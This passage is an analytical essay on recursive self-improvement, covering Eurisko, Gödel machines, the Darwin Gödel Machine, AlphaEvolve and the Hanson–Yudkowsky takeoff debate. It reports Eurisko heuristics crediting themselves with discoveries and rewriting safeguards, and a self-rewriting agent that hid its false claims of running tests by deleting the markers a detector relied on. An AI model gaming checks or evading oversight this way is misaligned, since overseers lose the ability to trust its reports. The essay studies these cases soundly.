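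Stuart Armstrong, another member of the list, offered a model in which agents start out artificially crippled and improve by removing the handicap from their offspring. He admitted it was crude. In his reply of 20 June, Mahoney said that the model would count only if the crippled agents could tell whether their offspring were free of the handicap, and that they could never surpass the original, uncrippled agent. If a chess program that looks eight moves ahead were cut back to two and then allowed to increase its own search depth, it would improve a great deal but stop at the original eight. Armstrong thought only a working example could show whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) was possible at or above the human level.

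Mahoney suggested using problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, an agent could make a randomly modified copy of itself and play chess against it, and the loser would die. He noted that the copy might cheat and that improvement would stop once the agents played perfect chess. Factoring ever larger numbers would avoid that limit, but the only reason to believe factoring is hard is that many people have tried and failed, so an agent that succeeded would show only that it was slightly better than they were. In his last version, the agents would duel using puzzles they made up. He expected this to fail because a random change usually makes a program worse and a duel is a poor test of intelligence.

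The arithmetic supports him if each copy plays only one game. If 1 change in 100 is an improvement, an improved copy beats its parent 55% of the time, and any other copy wins 45% of the time, then a copy that wins one game has only a 1.2% chance of being an improvement. Playing more games solves this problem. If a copy has to win at least 220 games out of 400, about half of the improved copies pass and roughly 1 in 25,000 of the others do, so a copy that passes is about 99% likely to be an improvement.

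DeepMind used almost exactly this rule in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from its rules by playing against itself. A new version replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, but as it improved, its own games became better training material. However, people wrote the learning procedure, which did not change during training, and skill at Go does not help a program write a better learning procedure.

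### Eurisko and its predecessor

The nearest thing to an existing example was more than 25 years old when Yudkowsky cited it against Hanson later in 2008. The work began with AM, a program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in the mid-1970s for his doctoral thesis. AM started with elementary concepts of set theory and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to look into next. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors, which leads to the primes. AM arrived at the primes and some well-known conjectures about them, but it didn't prove anything.

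AM eventually stopped making new discoveries. According to Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat built Eurisko to try to fix this. Eurisko stored a heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a record with labelled slots for when the rule applies, what it does, how much it is worth and who created it. One heuristic could therefore work on another. For example, one of Lenat's rules recommended specialising any heuristic that was usually useless but occasionally very good.

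Outsiders had trouble telling how much of this the programs really did. In a 1984 critique of AM, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained that its techniques remained obscure despite its impressive results. Lenat's thesis described a simple, uniform procedure, but the details he published did not fit it, and some heuristics seemed designed for a single discovery, such as the step from sets to numbers. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* attributes part of the dispute to Lenat's use of informal pseudocode to describe AM, which his critics misunderstood.

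Lenat and Brown's explanation of AM's success made it less mysterious and less impressive. AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, a language that suits mathematics well, so a small change to one of them often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took far more Lisp to write, and a small change usually broke them. Eurisko did better because Lenat had cut its heuristics into many short slots, so much of its power came from a notation that a person had chosen.

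Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game with a tournament in which each player designs a fleet in advance on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat had the program fight simulated battles between its own designs. The journalist George Johnson quotes Lenat as recalling that the changes to the designs were random at first, until Eurisko picked up patterns (more armour was better, smaller ships were better) and turned them into new heuristics. Every concept had a creator slot, which initially contained Lenat's name, but more and more of these slots contained the name of a heuristic as the battles went on.

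In 1981 Eurisko's fleet, made up mostly of small, slow, heavily armoured ships, won the national tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again by destroying its own damaged ships so that they would not slow the rest. The organisers threatened to abolish the competition if Eurisko won a third time, so Lenat withdrew it.

This was a real test, since Lenat had not written the rules or chosen the opponents, and his fleet could have lost. It showed that the designs were good, but not how much of the credit belonged to Eurisko. According to LessWrong's entry on the program, Lenat checked its results each morning and sometimes removed errors or unpromising heuristics. In 1983 he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko about 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. Comparing a fleet designed by Lenat without Eurisko to one designed by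 Eurisko without Lenat would have been more informative than his estimate.

Lenat also described a heuristic that rose almost to the maximum worth by finding valuable new discoveries and adding its own name to their lists of discoverers. Heuristics could rewrite any safeguard he added, so he eventually made a small part of the code impossible for them to change. Another heuristic directed Eurisko to delete machine-made heuristics because they were terrible, and it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

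Eurisko fails both of Mahoney's conditions. It selected designs through simulated battles whose rules someone else had written, and every morning a person told the program which of its ideas were bad. Some of its heuristics produced other useful heuristics, unlike AM's, but the process gradually stopped. Lenat came to think that Eurisko lacked general knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand. Running Eurisko with Cyc's knowledge would have tested his diagnosis, but he worked on Cyc itself for the rest of his career.

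Lenat did not release the source code either. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong post, complained that nobody had confirmed Eurisko's results after almost 30 years. It raised the possibility that Eurisko was another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. One contributor spent half an hour with Lenat's most detailed papers and still couldn't tell what the main loop looked like. A commenter on the post later searched for follow-up work and found almost none, apart from Ken Haase's disputed claim to have improved on the program.

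Yudkowsky was glad that the code was unpublished and did not want anyone to rebuild it. He thought a program that throws together whatever works was a first step down a path that could lead to AGI but not to Friendly AI. His caution may be prudent, but the claim will remain unchecked as long as the people most interested in it consider checking it dangerous.

In November 2023, three months after Lenat died, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reported that the code for both programs had been sitting in public archives. white-flame published the AM files in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, and seveno4's *EURISKO* provides a version of Eurisko that runs under Medley Interlisp, a revival of an old Lisp system. Stanford's library also lists a December 1975 printout of AM's code, Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp*. These sources confirm that the code for AM and Eurisko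 survives. The Traveller material is less certain, and the 2023 report puts a question mark after it. Anyone can now read the main loop, but repeating the 1981 victory would also require a record of everything Lenat deleted.

### How much a closed program can gain

One of Mahoney's objections to RSI was that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (also called Kolmogorov complexity, the program length K in AIXI's weights). If he was right, no program could write a successor more complex than itself.

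Taken literally, this is false. Peter de Blanc, whom Thomas McCabe quotes in a reply on the list, imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself and adds 1 to the copy's model number. This produces infinitely many different descendants. But for any K, fewer than 2^(K+1) programs are K bits or shorter, so only finitely many machines can be as simple as the first. Some descendant must therefore be more complex than the first machine, so at some point a machine must have built a child more complex than itself.

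A weaker statement is true. Let P₁ be a closed, deterministic program, meaning that it receives no input and flips no coins, and let each version write the next. Anyone who has P₁ and the number n can then obtain Pₙ by running P₁, running its output, and continuing in this way for n − 1 rounds. A complete description of Pₙ therefore needs only P₁, the number n and a short instruction to repeat. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, and marking where the number ends takes about 2 log₂ log₂ n more, so

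K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c

where c is the length of the repeat instruction and does not depend on n. After a million rounds log₂ n is about 20 and the marking costs about 9 bits. Another 999 million rounds would add only about 11 bits to the limit. Yampolskiy credits Mahoney with a proof that growth is at most logarithmic, and takes it to imply that an RSI program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

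But the extra bits only record which round it is, as in de Blanc's example, and have little to do with competence. McCabe pointed out that a billion PCs have nearly the same complexity as one. If they are identical, describing them all takes only about 30 more bits, and they can do far more work. Yudkowsky made the same point in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). The laws of physics might fit into 500 bits, and a program that ran them would produce a universe containing every civilisation that ever arises. Adding random bits to a program greatly increases its complexity without making it better at anything. His further claim that a closed system can never gain complexity is slightly too strong, for the reason de Blanc gave.

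AlphaGo Zero is a more practical example. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. If its developers had trained it on deterministic hardware, with pseudo-random numbers from a fixed seed, the training program and the number of steps would be enough to describe all the millions of weights in the finished network, so by Kolmogorov's measure it would have learned almost nothing.

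Kolmogorov complexity does not measure running time. The trained network is implicit in the training program, but someone has to run the computation before the network can play. When the argument resurfaced years later, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replied that a program can model the world better without being more complex. A comment on it adds that a program can improve just by finding a faster program that does the same job.

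The bound still prevents a closed program from turning itself into a predictor for arbitrarily complex sequences, since by Legg's theorem powerful predictors must be complex. Yudkowsky conceded that a closed program's mathematics is similarly limited, though at a level far beyond anything a civilisation would reach. The limit on prediction does not apply to a program that can take in complexity from outside through a camera or an internet connection, and McCabe noted that the input to any real device is hugely complex. But Yudkowsky argued that outside input would hardly raise the limit on mathematics, since a program can learn little mathematics from the real stars that it could not learn from a large enough simulation.

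In September 2008 Mahoney announced that he had written a "rather trivial" self-improving program and drafted a definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). As Yampolskiy restates it, each version of the program must write the next, which must do better at a fixed goal. This definition is very easy to satisfy. When the goal is to print a large number, a program that prints t + 1 after t seconds qualifies if its successor prints t + 2, and so on. Someone called Denis objected that there is no real distinction between a program and its data, so a program that "rewrites itself" is nothing special. Mahoney agreed that under his definitions RSI was no different from an ordinary program with a goal, and asked how anyone could define it meaningfully.

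In *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement*, Wang later defined a class of RSI systems precisely enough to simulate a simplified one, and found that its running time grew only logarithmically. This is closer to the mathematical model Mahoney wanted, but the simulation does not show that a program can recognise when a successor is better at a real task.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

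In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design, the Gödel machine, that comes much closer to meeting Mahoney's conditions. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that switching to the new program now would bring more expected utility than carrying on with the old one. One part of the program works on the machine's task while another searches for such a proof, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that adds up future rewards. When the search finds a proof, the machine switches to the new program.

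Suppose a machine has 1,000 seconds left and earns 1 unit of reward per second. Rewriting its code would stop its work for 10 seconds and then let it earn 1.1 units per second. The machine would earn 990 × 1.1 = 1,089 units with the rewrite and 1,000 without it, so it should make the change if it can prove these figures. With only 100 seconds left, it would earn 90 × 1.1 = 99 units with the rewrite and 100 without it, so it should keep its current code.

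A machine that keeps its old program also keeps searching for rewrites. If its axioms implied that a much better rewrite would turn up in five seconds, it could not prove that it should accept a worse one now. Schmidhuber could therefore call every accepted rewrite globally optimal, but only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof may still lead to a harmful rewrite.

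A bigger practical difficulty is finding any useful proof. The machine must ignore a helpful change if it cannot prove the benefit, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any fixed set of axioms leaves some truths unprovable. Yampolskiy lists further obstacles to self-improvement by proof. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent formal system from proving its own soundness, so a machine cannot simply reason that its successor's proofs will be reliable because they follow the same rules as its own. A machine might also put off a change forever if it could always prove that making the change later would be just as good.

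Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proved a related limit. He considers agents that only list the statements they know, and ranks them by the largest computable ordinals they can recognise. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. If agent A knows the code of agent B and knows that everything B knows is true, then A ranks strictly above B. Any descending sequence of ordinals must end, so there can be no endless chain of agents in which each knows both these things about the next.

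Alexander presents this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. It is weak evidence about actual programs, because engineers can build a successor by relying on tests, without proving that it will never be wrong about anything. A Gödel machine is not allowed to rely on tests, which is why it meets Mahoney's requirements so well in theory. It judges its own changes and needs no outside advice once it has its axioms and goal. But when Yampolskiy surveyed the field in 2015, he knew of no working recursively self-improving software.

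### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a LessWrong post from about 2022, reported no known example of an automatically designed learning method in wide use, but said this might soon change because machine-learning tools were getting good at coding. Three years later, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites itself, as in Schmidhuber's design, but uses a test instead of a proof.

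The system starts with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent edits its own code, following a suggestion based on tasks it has failed. If the new version still works, it joins the archive even when it scores lower than its parent, because its descendants may score highly.

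After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source software, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better tools for editing files and a step that generates several solutions and chooses among them. These changes also helped when the researchers swapped in other language models.

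Most of this gain did not depend on recursion. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote all the changes to later agents, so the agent making the changes never improved. That run still reached about 39%. The remaining 11 points are the best available estimate of how much the agents gained by becoming better at improving themselves. The estimate is rough because each score is based on about 200 tasks and has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

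The developers also ran into Lenat's problem. They asked the system to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have run tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector used to catch such claims. The developers caught this because the system keeps a traceable record of the changes that led to each agent. The agents could not change the underlying language model or the procedure for picking parents.

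Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, applies a similar loop to algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator written by the user scores the results, and the best programs become starting points for further changes. Schmid reports in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. This is the kind of problem Mahoney recommended in 2008, hard to solve but easy to check.

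AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, in the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel became 23% faster, but this shortened training by only about 1%. The February 2009 SL4 post *simplistic models of capability growth* had included a model for such cases, in which each cycle of work has to pass through a part the system can modify and a part it can't. Making the kernel 23% faster saves 19% of the time spent on it, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%.

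Mahoney's first condition would remove the outside tests. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews several experiments that give some evidence of what happens without them. When a language model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, the gains level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often make their reasoning worse by revising it. Successive models trained on their predecessors' output also deteriorate, a process known as model collapse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached strong RSI, in which the ability to improve itself keeps growing.

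More recent systems try to reduce how much people have to specify in advance. The Huxley Gödel Machine, from late 2025, judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, since a high score does not guarantee that an agent is good at producing better ones. This measure is closer to the definition of RSI than a benchmark score is. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine could benefit from its own progress because writing agents and taking the tests are both coding tasks. An agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers, for example, does not necessarily get better at rewriting itself. The agents in the newer system can therefore also edit the procedure that produces new agents. They added a persistent memory and a way of tracking performance, which carried over to other kinds of task.

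The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system, also improves the evaluator that judges the agents. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that the evaluator stays the same during each phase so that scores are comparable. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator can replace it only if it does better on trusted examples with known answers. The system then discards the old evaluator's scores. This raises the limit that Mahoney worried about, but the trusted examples still come from outside the system, and without them a new evaluator could replace the old one just by being more lenient.

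| System | What it can change | What decides whether a change survives | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its concepts and most of its heuristics | Simulated battles, and Lenat each morning | A small protected core |
| Gödel machine (a design) | All of its code | Its own proof | The truth of its axioms |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Coding benchmarks | The language model, the tests, the choice of parents |
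| AlphaEvolve | The program it is working on | An evaluator written by the user | The evaluator and the language models |
| Hyperagents | The agent and the procedure for rewriting it | Scores on set tasks | The language model and the scoring |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agent and its evaluator | The current evaluator | The trusted examples |

All the systems in the table that anyone has run fail Mahoney's first condition, because people chose the tests. It is less clear whether the recent ones fail his second, because he worded it in two ways. In June 2008 he barred outside information on how to improve. That seems to exclude these systems, because their language models were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including a good deal about how to build agents. In September he restated the condition as a ban on information "not available at the start", which would allow a language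 model that is part of the first version.

Mahoney's conditions are also stricter than the claim he wanted to test. Good's machine could design better machines by building them and trying them out, as engineers do, and still set off an intelligence explosion. Mahoney seems to have thought so too, because he listed the computer-aided design of faster computers among the things he might count as self-improvement. AlphaEvolve does something very similar when it speeds up the training of Gemini models, even though people write every test that its programs have to pass.

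## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether a single AI project could improve its own system so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM". By Hanson's account, both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and both thought long-term trends only weakly informative about it. They disagreed about how likely it was that a hand-coded AI (one that programmers write, rather than a software copy of a human brain) would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

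Those numbers made the dispute hard to settle by waiting. If Hanson's probability was exactly 1% and Yudkowsky's exactly 10%, a sudden takeoff would favour Yudkowsky by 10 to 1. If machine intelligence arrived without one, an outcome Hanson would have given 99% and Yudkowsky 90%, that would favour Hanson by only 1.1 to 1. Anyone who wanted to change the odds much before the event had to find evidence in the past, and much of the debate was about which parts of the past were relevant.

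### Growth transitions and Engelbart's team

Hanson wanted to use abstractions that economists had already tried out on other cases. By an abstraction he meant a description that leaves out some details of a thing so that it can be compared with others. The details worth keeping depend on the purpose, so a hammer's length and head mass matter for working out how hard it hits, while its colour and texture matter for deciding whether it would look good on a wall. Hanson thought machine intelligence might resemble farming in the ways that matter for growth, even though the two would differ in nearly every detail.

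Hanson saw a long history of steady growth interrupted by a few sudden accelerations, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern held, another transition was perhaps already due and would be well overdue in a century. It would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month. The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, so growth would become 180 to 780 times faster. Hanson estimated that farming had sped up growth by a factor of about 100.

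This forecast is fairly specific. It would be contradicted by a new growth mode with a doubling time of a year or an hour, or by two more centuries of growth at the present rate. Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series broke down. Hanson said he gave this a probability of between a quarter and a half, so it would be "only one or two bits of surprise". He could hardly have claimed more confidence with only four transitions as evidence, but this means a failed forecast would be only weak evidence against his method.

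The series also does not show who would own the growth, since an economy that doubles every month could belong to one company or to millions of people. On that question, Hanson relied on a separate argument about how easily innovations leak. Early humans left chimpanzees far behind because a useful change in a human brain could not spread to other species. The first farmers and factory owners had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Hanson expected AI projects to leak as well. In the case he had studied most, software emulations of human brains, he found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead.

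Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, replied that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months, and some for much longer. A few months might be enough for a project whose workers were software, since it could copy the best ones a million times and run them at high speed. Leakage is probably the easiest part of Hanson's case to check without an AI, because historians can find out how long competitors took to copy past inventions. Hanson and Shulman, however, argued from only a handful of examples.

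Hanson's favourite example was UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closer to trying it than anyone else. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of designing computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

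Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing in remarkable detail, but his team did not come close to taking over anything. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had been able to see modern software. He argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why, if UberTool was unreasonable, a small team with a self-improving AI was any more reasonable.

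Yudkowsky was at first astonished that anyone would compare a mouse to a self-improving AI. After reading Engelbart's proposal, he argued that Engelbart's tools had improved the wrong thing. Cutting and pasting saves a writer time at the typewriter, but most of the work of writing happens in the brain, which a mouse doesn't improve. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the work by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would be a real gain of 2%. His team also took most of its technology from outside. If a team makes 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% better at making it, its overall progress speeds up by half a percent.

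The answer is plausible, but the percentages were guesses. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that he was interested only in improvements that lead to better tools for making tools, which excluded office work. Someone could have measured such improvements, for example by timing programmers as they built new software with and without the previous generation's tools. Without that measurement, Engelbart's failure fits both accounts, because each implies that a company of human toolmakers will not take over the world. Their predictions differ only when the toolmaker is itself a machine that can be improved.

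### Yudkowsky's argument from causes

Yudkowsky thought that the right way to make a forecast depends on the problem. Engineers can plot the course of the first moon rocket before launch because they understand each part precisely. People planning an ordinary project do better to ask how long similar projects took, because their own step-by-step plans are nearly always too optimistic. He thought that neither method worked for machine intelligence, because there were no similar cases and nobody understood the parts well enough to calculate. He instead proposed a "weak inside view", which meant reasoning about causes and drawing loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favored one side.

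Yudkowsky gave one example of a conclusion he would defend. If better-designed minds running at a million times human speed replaced human engineers, technological progress ought to go faster. He declined to say how much faster, or whether the growth would be exponential, but he would be "downright indignant" if such minds made slower progress than people do. The prediction rules out that outcome, but it is so safe that Hanson could accept it without giving up anything he cared about, and nobody could check it until the minds existed.

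Hanson tried to derive a better test from a distinction Yudkowsky had drawn in June 2008 between processes that produce designs, such as natural selection and the human brain, and the designs themselves, such as cats and bridges. Changes to the processes are rare. Sex was one, because it altered how natural selection works. After such a change, Yudkowsky wrote, "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson concluded that, on this view, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the arrival of natural selection and of human culture, the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science, and smaller ones with everything else.

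Hanson then compared Yudkowsky's scheme with the historical record. One list of the main events in the fossil record puts the first cells at 3.8 billion years ago, filamentous bacteria at 3.5, single cells with nuclei at 1.8, sexual reproduction at 1.1 and many-celled animals at 0.6. He judged that perhaps two of the five were changes of the second rank in Yudkowsky's scheme, and none was of the first. Farming and industry had increased growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans had, though they did not change the brain. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote was of little use to farmers.

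Yudkowsky had never thought to derive predictions of this kind, and he praised Hanson for trying, but he objected that growth was the wrong thing to measure. A new kind of wolf that burns 10% more energy and hunts 20% better can replace the old kind. A fixed supply of prey will then feed about 9% fewer wolves, so the better design would reduce the population. He would have preferred to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, and he suggested that a laboratory could test how this speed depends on population size. He also said that an ordinary innovation can have an enormous effect if it makes many others possible.

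All of this is sensible biology, but it meant that very little in history could test the theory. If a change to the process can leave no visible trace while a change to the products can transform the world, then neither Hanson's list of fossils nor any other list could count against the theory. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he hoped there was some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on how heavily he relied on them. He would need a close fit to the data to predict a doubling time, but he thought he needed much less to say whether a slow takeoff was likely, because he believed that only a narrow range of conditions would produce one.

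### Flat or explosive growth

His reason for believing this came from nuclear physics. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of uranium and graphite into a pile. Whether the reaction grew or died away depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. When his team pulled out the last control rod, k rose to 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. Had k been 0.9994, about a tenth of a percent lower, each starting neutron would have led to about 1,700 neutrons in all and the reaction would have died away.

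For a self-improving AI, k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. It plays the same role as the ratio r in the simple model of Yudkowsky's 1998 argument. He thought Eurisko had stalled because its k was below 1. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", two posts from early December, he argued that a system whose output goes back into its own design will either stall or improve explosively. Growth at a moderate pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered unlikely.

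Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that returns need not diminish too quickly. Natural selection acted on our ancestors with roughly constant pressure, and it does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further step towards human intelligence. He also used evolution to argue against Hanson's way of forecasting. In one post, two imaginary observers argue about early humans. They have seen the whole history of the universe up to then, but never an intelligent being. The sceptic reasons from past rates of evolution and finds it absurd that brains could design a complex machine within a thousand years. The believer's predictions are closer to what happened, but even his boldest guess is far too slow.

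The dialogue is a good warning against extrapolation, but Yudkowsky wrote it knowing the outcome. It does not show how often bold predictions have been right. For every surprise as large as the human brain, there may have been many promising novelties that came to nothing, and a dialogue about a known success leaves them out.

The claim that growth must be either flat or explosive is more useful because it rules out steady improvement. An AI that did most of its own development and improved steadily for twenty years would be strong evidence against it. A stalled program would not, since Yudkowsky could say that its k was below 1, and neither would an explosion. The claim therefore depends on how narrow the range between flat and explosive growth is.

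The middle looks wider if growth follows a smooth law. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) examines a model of Bostrom's in which a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and resistance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, as it might once the system has made all the easy improvements, intelligence grows linearly. The table adds two more cases. Each system starts at an intelligence of 1 and initially improves by 1 unit per unit of time.

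| Resistance to improvement | Time to double | Time to reach 10 times | Time to reach 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 1.0 | 9 | 999 |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | 0.8 | 4.3 | 61 |
| Stays constant | 0.7 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Falls with the square root of intelligence | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Only the system in the last row reaches infinite intelligence in a finite time, at time 2. The others neither stall nor explode in that sense, and they don't need finely tuned returns to avoid either outcome. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument considerably, but the slower systems could still be dangerous, because the table doesn't specify a unit of time. The system in the second row takes 61 units to become a thousand times more intelligent. That is 61 years if the unit is a year but two and a half days if it is an hour, and Yudkowsky expected machines to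 think very fast.

In the first column, the four systems take between 0.6 and 1.0 units of time to double. Noisy data would easily hide that difference, so doubling times are unlikely to give an early warning. The difference is obvious by the time the systems have grown tenfold, but by then more than two-thirds of the time before the fastest one reaches infinity has passed.

Benthall proposes studying particular tasks instead of speculating about intelligence in general, and he starts with prediction. A program can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy and speed have upper limits on any given hardware. He argues that a program can't intelligently improve its starting assumptions without data, which must come from the outside world. He concludes that a program could not set off an intelligence explosion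 just by rewriting its own code. But an upper limit only constrains a program that is near it, and Benthall does not estimate how near any program is. His approach suggests measuring how quickly further gains on a task become harder to find.

### Testing nearby and applying far away

Hanson thought that new abstractions were too easy to invent. On 3 December he published "Test Near, Apply Far". According to the summary by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, it advises against inventing abstractions that deal only with distant things, and in favour of making sure that the ones you endorse "pay their rent here, or at least nearby". "Near" means wherever data are plentiful. A wrong theory about word processors or steam engines will soon conflict with the data, whereas one that applies only to superintelligent machines can go unrefuted for decades.

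Yudkowsky replied the next day with "Underconstrained Abstractions". He agreed that one should check abstractions against history where possible, but pointed out that the same history usually confirms several at once. Suppose, as in Moore's Law, that computer chips have doubled in speed every two years throughout the historical record. One theory is that chips simply double in speed every two years. Another is that they double after every two years of engineers' thinking. Both theories fit the record perfectly, because all the engineers had human brains that ran at the same speed.

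If the engineers are programs that run on the chips they design, each doubling still takes two years according to the first theory. According to the second, the engineers think twice as fast after each doubling, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many would occur within four years if physical limits did not intervene. A third theory, in which each doubling needs more thought than the last, falls somewhere between them. A theory's success under familiar conditions does not show which of the three applies under very different ones.

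He made a similar complaint about Martin Weitzman's theory of "recombinant growth" (1998), which Hanson had recommended to him. In this theory, people create new ideas by combining old ones. A society with 1,000 ideas can form 499,500 pairs or about 166 million groups of three. If its researchers can try only 1,000 combinations a year, they have centuries of work in either case, and growth will look the same. Data that fit the theory therefore confirm only that there are more ideas than people can explore, and don't support the mathematics of combinations. Someone who built an AI on that mathematics would soon find out how little it explains about where good ideas come from.

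Yudkowsky's objection was logically sound, and it applies to Hanson's growth series, since many different causes could have produced four accelerations. But it also applies to Yudkowsky's own examples. The evolution of the human brain is a single case, and it fits both the theory that bigger brains are better at inventing things and the theory that humans pulled ahead by passing knowledge to one another. Hanson's rule at least gives a reason to reject some theories. Neither of them had a case in which the speed, number or quality of the researchers changed while everything else stayed the same, which they would have needed to decide between the theories about chips.

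### What would have counted against a fast takeoff

People who defended a fast takeoff named some observations that would surprise them. Yudkowsky gave several in the debate, in addition to his ten-year limit of 1998. In a later online discussion, someone tried to work out how data could ever surprise a believer in fast takeoff, and a participant who admitted to knowing little about AI replied directly.

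| Who | What would count against the claim | When anyone could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | A seed AI stays at the human level for more than ten years | Ten years after such an AI exists |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Minds that think a million times faster make slower progress than human engineers | After superintelligence exists |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 (implied) | An AI that does its own development improves at a steady, moderate pace | Some years after it takes over the work |
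| Participant in the later discussion | An AI at or slightly above the human level does not go on to improve itself | After human-level AI exists |
| The same participant | Human-level AI turns out to be impossible in principle | At any time, if someone could prove it |

These conditions make the claim falsifiable, but all of them except the proof of impossibility, which nobody expected, come too late to help someone decide what to do beforehand. The person asking had noticed this and wanted to know when people should give up waiting and turn to other problems, but the reply did not include a date.

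In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) give a clearer starting point. The explosion can begin only when an AGI understands its own design well enough to improve it, or when a suitably qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". A machine that could run a household but not do research would bring only growth as usual, since people would still be doing the thinking. This condition is helpful because a laboratory would know whether it had such an AGI. However, if an AGI joined a laboratory and progress did not speed up, a defender could excuse the failure by saying that the AGI was not yet qualified.

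The article also makes the forecast easier to satisfy, because Loosemore and Goertzel would accept even a century-long climb to a thousand times human intelligence as "an explosion of sorts". Hanson could agree to that without changing any of his views. Loosemore and Goertzel then review possible bottlenecks listed by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the future of technology, including investment, hardware and the slowness of experiments. They argue that none is likely to prevent an explosion, but concede that the factors interact in too many ways for any reliable conclusion.

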